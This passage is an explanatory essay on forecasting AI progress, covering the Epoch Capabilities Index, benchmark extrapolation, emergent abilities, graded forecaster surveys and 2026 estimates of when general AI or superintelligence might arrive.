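An index with one ability per model is based on the assumption that models which do better on one benchmark generally do better on the others, and on the whole they do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's single ability explains on average 81% of the variation in its results. Ho and colleagues also cite Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, who found that a few underlying factors explain much of the variation between language models' benchmark scores.

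The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests what a model can work out from images. Gemini models do the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for the two factors that best explain benchmark scores and found the first was close to the index. He called the second "Claudiness", and models that score high on it are good at code but weaker at vision and mathematics.

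A strong general factor doesn't prove that models have a general ability, as the Atari results showed. Ho and colleagues' main analysis covers almost three years of models, and the newer ones had more computing power, more data and better training, which could raise scores on most tests at once. The evidence for a general ability would be stronger if models with similar overall scores also did about equally well on an unfamiliar test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.1 and 161.6 on the index, but Opus 5 scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in how ARC Prize ran the two models may explain part of that gap.

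Comparing models with people makes the problem more obvious. Most people find the ARC-AGI puzzles easy but can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles. A single scale can't fit both results, because whichever group it ranks higher does worse on one of the tests.

A version of the index from August 2026 therefore rates every model and every group of people on four abilities: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering older kinds of exam questions. It predicted hidden scores clearly better than a version with one ability. On science, the best models were ahead of every human group, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

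But four abilities are harder to estimate than one. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six for each model or human group. With so little data, each run of the calculation produced a different set of abilities until its designers added assumptions, such as that a new model in a series is usually better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs gave different estimates from the rest of how good people are at long tasks. A single index doesn't show differences between skills, but it gives forecasters a longer and more stable record.

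A one-point gain on the index may not always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale that measures AI improvement in equal units, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without such a scale, he thinks, claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall have no clear meaning. A benchmark score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

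The index partly addresses this, because a one-point gain changes the log-odds of a given benchmark score by the same amount wherever the model starts. But equal gains on the index may not be equally useful. Going from 150 to 160 may matter far more in practice than going from 140 to 150 if it makes a model reliable enough to work alone, or far less if the tests have little to do with useful work. So a steady trend in the index supports forecasts of the index and of similar benchmarks, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming more useful at a steady rate.

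### From the index to a single benchmark

In principle, a forecaster can extend the trend in ability and use the S-curve to predict the score on any benchmark. But a small error in the ability forecast can produce a large error in the predicted score. In the invented example above, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, while a model half a unit weaker scores 27% and a model half a unit stronger scores 73%. On Ho and colleagues' scale, half a unit is less than a year's progress.

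Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made forecasts of this kind in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six methods on past data from 38 language models. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute, while others first predicted an overall measure of ability and then converted it into a score. For their real forecasts, they used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then used the rating to predict the benchmark score.

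Pimpale and colleagues predicted that at the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and that a general model in a simple set-up would solve 54%. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved 80.9% in Anthropic's own test and about 74% in a deliberately minimal set-up. The forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high, and the forecast for simple ones was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because their method didn't allow for models that reason for longer. They had also expected elaborate set-ups to matter much more than they did. They forecast a gap of 33 points between the two kinds of agent, and the actual gap was about 7.

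Other research tries to predict a large model's score on a task from the scores of smaller models. According to Ho and colleagues, David Owen found in 2024 that benchmark performance is moderately predictable from training compute. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found a predictable trend in only 18 of them, or 39%. On other tasks, scores got worse as models grew, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear pattern. Small changes to an experiment could turn one kind of result into another.

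This is consistent with the steadiness of the index, because an average over many tasks can rise smoothly while most of the individual tasks behave irregularly, as it did on Atari. But it means that a good forecast of the index can't simply be converted into a good forecast for a particular task.

The sudden jumps are the subject of a longer debate. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only if every step is right:

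| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On a problem with many steps, a model's accuracy on each step can rise from 50% to 70% while the model still appears unable to solve the whole problem. A similar rise from 70% to 90% then looks like a breakthrough. The jump disappears if researchers score each step.

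This helps forecasters only if they can measure the steps in advance. A user who needs the whole answer cares about the second column, which does jump. The index has the same weakness with new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are probably too high, because nearly all the scores are still on the flat part of the curve near zero. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect progress later than it comes. Extending the early ARC-AGI-3 scores would have led to the same mistake.

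### Was any break forecast?

The index has been steady for long stretches. From September 2024 to June 2026, it followed a straight line closely enough that the later records could have been predicted from six early ones. But researchers identified the 2024 change in trend only afterwards, by fitting lines to the scores on either side, and the earlier scores showed no sign of it. The same is true of the possible change since late 2025.

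In 2025, Ho and colleagues warned that their forecast could be wrong if growth in computing power slowed, which would hold progress back, or if AI systems helped with AI research, which would speed it up. *AI 2027* had already built its scenario around AI speeding up AI research. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is correct, this speedup has begun. But Ho and colleagues gave no probability, date or size with their warning, and they left it out of the forecast itself.

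Epoch AI's 90% range also leaves out the chance that the slope will change. It allows only for the scatter of records around the line and for uncertainty about the current slope. The index has had one clear break and one possible break in under four years. That is too few to estimate how often breaks happen, but enough to suggest that a range for several years ahead should be considerably wider.

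## Does forecasting benchmark scores help to forecast general AI?

In December 2024, AI Digest, a project that runs forecasting surveys about AI, asked people to predict how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. It also asked when they expected high-level machine intelligence, so one can check whether people who forecast benchmark scores well agree on when general AI will arrive. Epoch AI analysed the answers and counted 421 forecasters, most of whom had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

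### Accurate on scores, less so on effects

The forecasters predicted the best score on five benchmarks related to AI research. On RE-Bench, a system scores 0 if its solution matches the code it starts with and 1 if it matches a strong human solution.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
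| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 soon after the survey opened, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

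The forecasters judged their own uncertainty well, though. For each benchmark, about 130 to 150 of them gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it.

The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (one month's revenue times twelve) to rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained that figure. The starting figure was out of date, but this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

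The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. Brundage also did best where he had a trend to extend.

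People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The early group averaged −0.014 on Epoch AI's scoring and the later group +0.059, a difference that could easily be chance because individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

An outcome can settle a dispute only if the two sides gave it clearly different probabilities. Someone who expects general AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 may both forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath but disagree about how much work a system with that score could take over. A score of 40.7% then gives neither a reason to change their date. The survey was also a narrow test because it included few people who thought general AI was many decades away. Even in the later group, about four-fifths expected high-level machine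 intelligence during the 2030s.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey and now works at METR, published forecasts for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, she essentially extended the trend. The record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and she forecast 169. The record had reached 174 by November, so her forecast was at least 5 points too low.

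Cotra also expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to grow from just under five hours to 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her forecast much too conservative, although the 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Her other forecasts were about tasks. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored these forecasts on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

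| Area | 80% task | By August | 20% task | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Logistics | organise a child's birthday party | unclear | organise a wedding for 100 guests | far from done |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute video | close | make a ten-minute film of festival standard | not done |
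| Game design | make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | not done |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | write a paper fit for a top journal | done "in spirit" |

Cotra judged that AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in game play and game design, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Overall, she thought AI was meeting milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had expected. Her probabilities imply that AI should manage five of the ten tasks by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. By a generous count it had managed four, which fits her estimate, although the difference is only one task.

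Cotra included game play because it tests in-context learning, which is learning within a single run without any change to the system's weights. She wants to know how much an agent improves over several hours of playing a game when its harness contains nothing designed for that game. This is closer to cross-domain learning than the usual Atari scores were. Pokémon is an imperfect test because people have been writing guides to it for decades. For the harder milestone, which AI had not met, she chose Slay the Spire 2, partly because a model would have had much less chance to memorise advice about it.

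Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform the leading human expert in every field. In August she did not think faster progress on the ten tasks should automatically raise those probabilities. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

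### What 352 researchers expected in 2016

The survey behind the 2061 date for high-level machine intelligence provides a longer test. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Besides general AI, the survey covered 32 narrower milestones. For each one, a few dozen of the researchers estimated when it would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

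Three of the milestones were about playing many games:

| Milestone | Median estimate from 2016 |
|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 6.6 years |
| Beat professional game testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 8.8 years |
| Play a randomly chosen computer game as well as a novice, within ten minutes | 12.4 years |

The researchers expected the last of these to take longest, although it requires only a novice's skill. They evidently thought that learning an unfamiliar game quickly was harder than mastering all the Atari games with unlimited practice.

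Agent57 beat the human reference in all 57 of the usual Atari games in March 2020, less than four years after the survey. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) examined whether this met the second milestone. The human scores came from professional testers for at least 49 of the games, and as far as Grace could tell, Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge. There are hundreds of Atari games, but 50 of the 57 were chosen more or less at random, so a system that could master these could probably master the rest. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible.

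The median researcher had given only a 10% chance that it would be feasible by 2021, and a 50% chance by 2026. But only 19 people had answered one version of the question and 20 the other. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters should see about three of 32 milestones reached by the dates they gave a 10% chance, so one early success is weak evidence against their forecasts.

The milestone forecasts as a whole looked good at first, as Levermore's Brier score of 0.21 suggests. In June 2023, the writer Scott Alexander graded them himself in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. He counted the Atari milestone as unmet, but he described it as beating the best human players, whereas the researchers had forecast when AI would beat professional testers.

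Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly different researchers, and the forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than forecast and none arrived later. Several had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI system had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the researchers expected that in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

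Alexander's explanation is that people give whatever delay sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, and give the same delay whenever they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical forecast date was three years later in the second. If he is right, the 2016 researchers did well partly because progress over the next few years happened to match the delays they habitually give.

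The researchers surveyed also thought it would take 43 years, until about 2059, before AI could routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. The milestone also requires AI to come up with its own theorems, but it now looks likely to arrive decades earlier than forecast. Good scores on the milestones of the first six years did not indicate how accurate this forecast would be.

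The dates for general AI were even less reliable because they depended on the wording of the question. The researchers gave a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead, the figure was 122 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Estimates were also about 29% shorter when the survey asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50% than when it asked for the chance by a given year, although the two questions are logically equivalent.

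### The missing threshold

To forecast general AI by extrapolation, one needs a trend and also a threshold, the score at which a system would count as general AI. Suppose an index stands at 100 at the start of 2027 and will certainly rise by 10 points a year. Three forecasters accept this line but choose different thresholds:

| Threshold | Date of general AI |
|---|---|
| 120 | start of 2029 |
| 150 | start of 2032 |
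| 200 | start of 2037 |

The forecast dates for general AI differ by eight years, although nobody disagrees about the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Better forecasts of the index can't bring the dates closer together, because no person or job has a score on it that marks the arrival of general AI, as Kasparov's rating marked the threshold in chess.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has had to choose such a threshold. It forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) bases the date on METR's time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that a system would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. In April he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed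 him. Tripling a time horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, so at the four-month doubling time he assumed, the lower threshold brings the date forward by about six months.

By August the group doubted that this kind of threshold made sense, because they thought it unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They preferred to extrapolate uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the threshold at 20, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate takes about 21 months, so uplift would reach the threshold in May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the value in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

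A forecast using this measure depends less on the threshold and more on the starting point. A METR study found uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, while Anthropic's employees estimated 4. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the wait is 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

Other forecasters take their threshold from the human brain. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes how Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10^16 operations a second, extended Moore's law, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Other estimates of the brain's speed are ten times lower. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, using a lower estimate makes the predicted date more than six years earlier. Cotra's model of this kind gave a median of 2052 in 2020, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040, partly because she lowered her bar for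 what counted.

The definition of general AI matters as much as the measure. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the expected wait. Some forecasts give no definition. In October 2026 the annual *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody can grade this prediction a year later without knowing what would count as AGI.

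### Best evidence or weak proxy?

People who rely on benchmark trends know about these problems. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues still considered METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate programming. A forecaster who ignores it has to rely on impressions of how hard the remaining problems are, and the 2022 survey shows that such impressions can be badly wrong. Recent forecasts have also erred mostly by expecting too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), AI researchers and the general public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

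The AI Futures Project, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress at first. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario. By August 2026 the group put the figure at 70 to 90%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher now at Google DeepMind, accepts that benchmark scores are rising quickly but doubts that they show when AI will be able to do most people's jobs. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so it is unclear which trend to extend. Existing benchmarks leave out much of what makes jobs hard. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, whose tasks give quick, clear feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

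Erdil prefers revenue, partly because it provides a rough threshold. People around the world earn something like $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, so AI that did all of it might earn about that much. Extending the exponential growth in sales of the chipmaker Nvidia gave a date seven or eight years away. But growth usually slows as an industry gets larger, and Erdil's median estimate in April 2025 was about twenty years.

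Forecasting from revenue avoids having to interpret a test score, but the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through Nvidia's recent sales put general AI centuries away. So far, growth has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025. At that rate it would reach $20 trillion in early 2030, or in 2035 if it only doubled each year. Low revenue is therefore no longer a strong reason to dismiss the benchmark trends, though few industries keep growing fivefold a year for long.

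A forecaster can also expect rapid progress and still reject the inference that AI with high benchmark scores can do people's jobs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 2030. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people use in their jobs.

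### Estimates in late 2026

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in November because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. From this finding, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They now expect AI to become so good at research in 2027 that a company would do better with AI alone than with a team of the best human researchers and no AI.

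They support this with several simple extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the extrapolations rely on what Anthropic has published about its own staff and research. If their model could miss a large acceleration three months ahead, its forecasts for the next year deserve only modest trust.

The table compares estimates made in 2026. Lifland and colleagues and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Christiano's estimate comes from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo and Erdil gave theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published on 27 November. Lee reports the spring estimate from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters.

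| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | superintelligence able to overthrow a government | one in three within a year |
| Kokotajlo | an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | the same event | about 20% before 2029 |
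| Patel | superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Erdil | full automation | median 2040 |
| LEAP panel | AI better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | median 2050 |

LEAP's median is more than twenty years later than the earliest estimates, even though LEAP uses a less demanding definition than Lifland and colleagues do. Different definitions therefore can't explain the whole spread.

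Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can greatly speed up its own improvement without more computers or real-world data. Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate AI research in 2027 or soon after, and to use existing computers so much more efficiently that years of progress take months. Erdil thinks research also depends on running large experiments, so a fixed supply of computers would soon limit it. He gives such runaway progress a 10 to 20% chance of happening in the next three years. The past trend in benchmark scores can't show who is right, because the two disagree about whether that trend is about to change.

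Their disagreement is not about games. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, by the end of 2027, but still doesn't expect full automation until around 2040.
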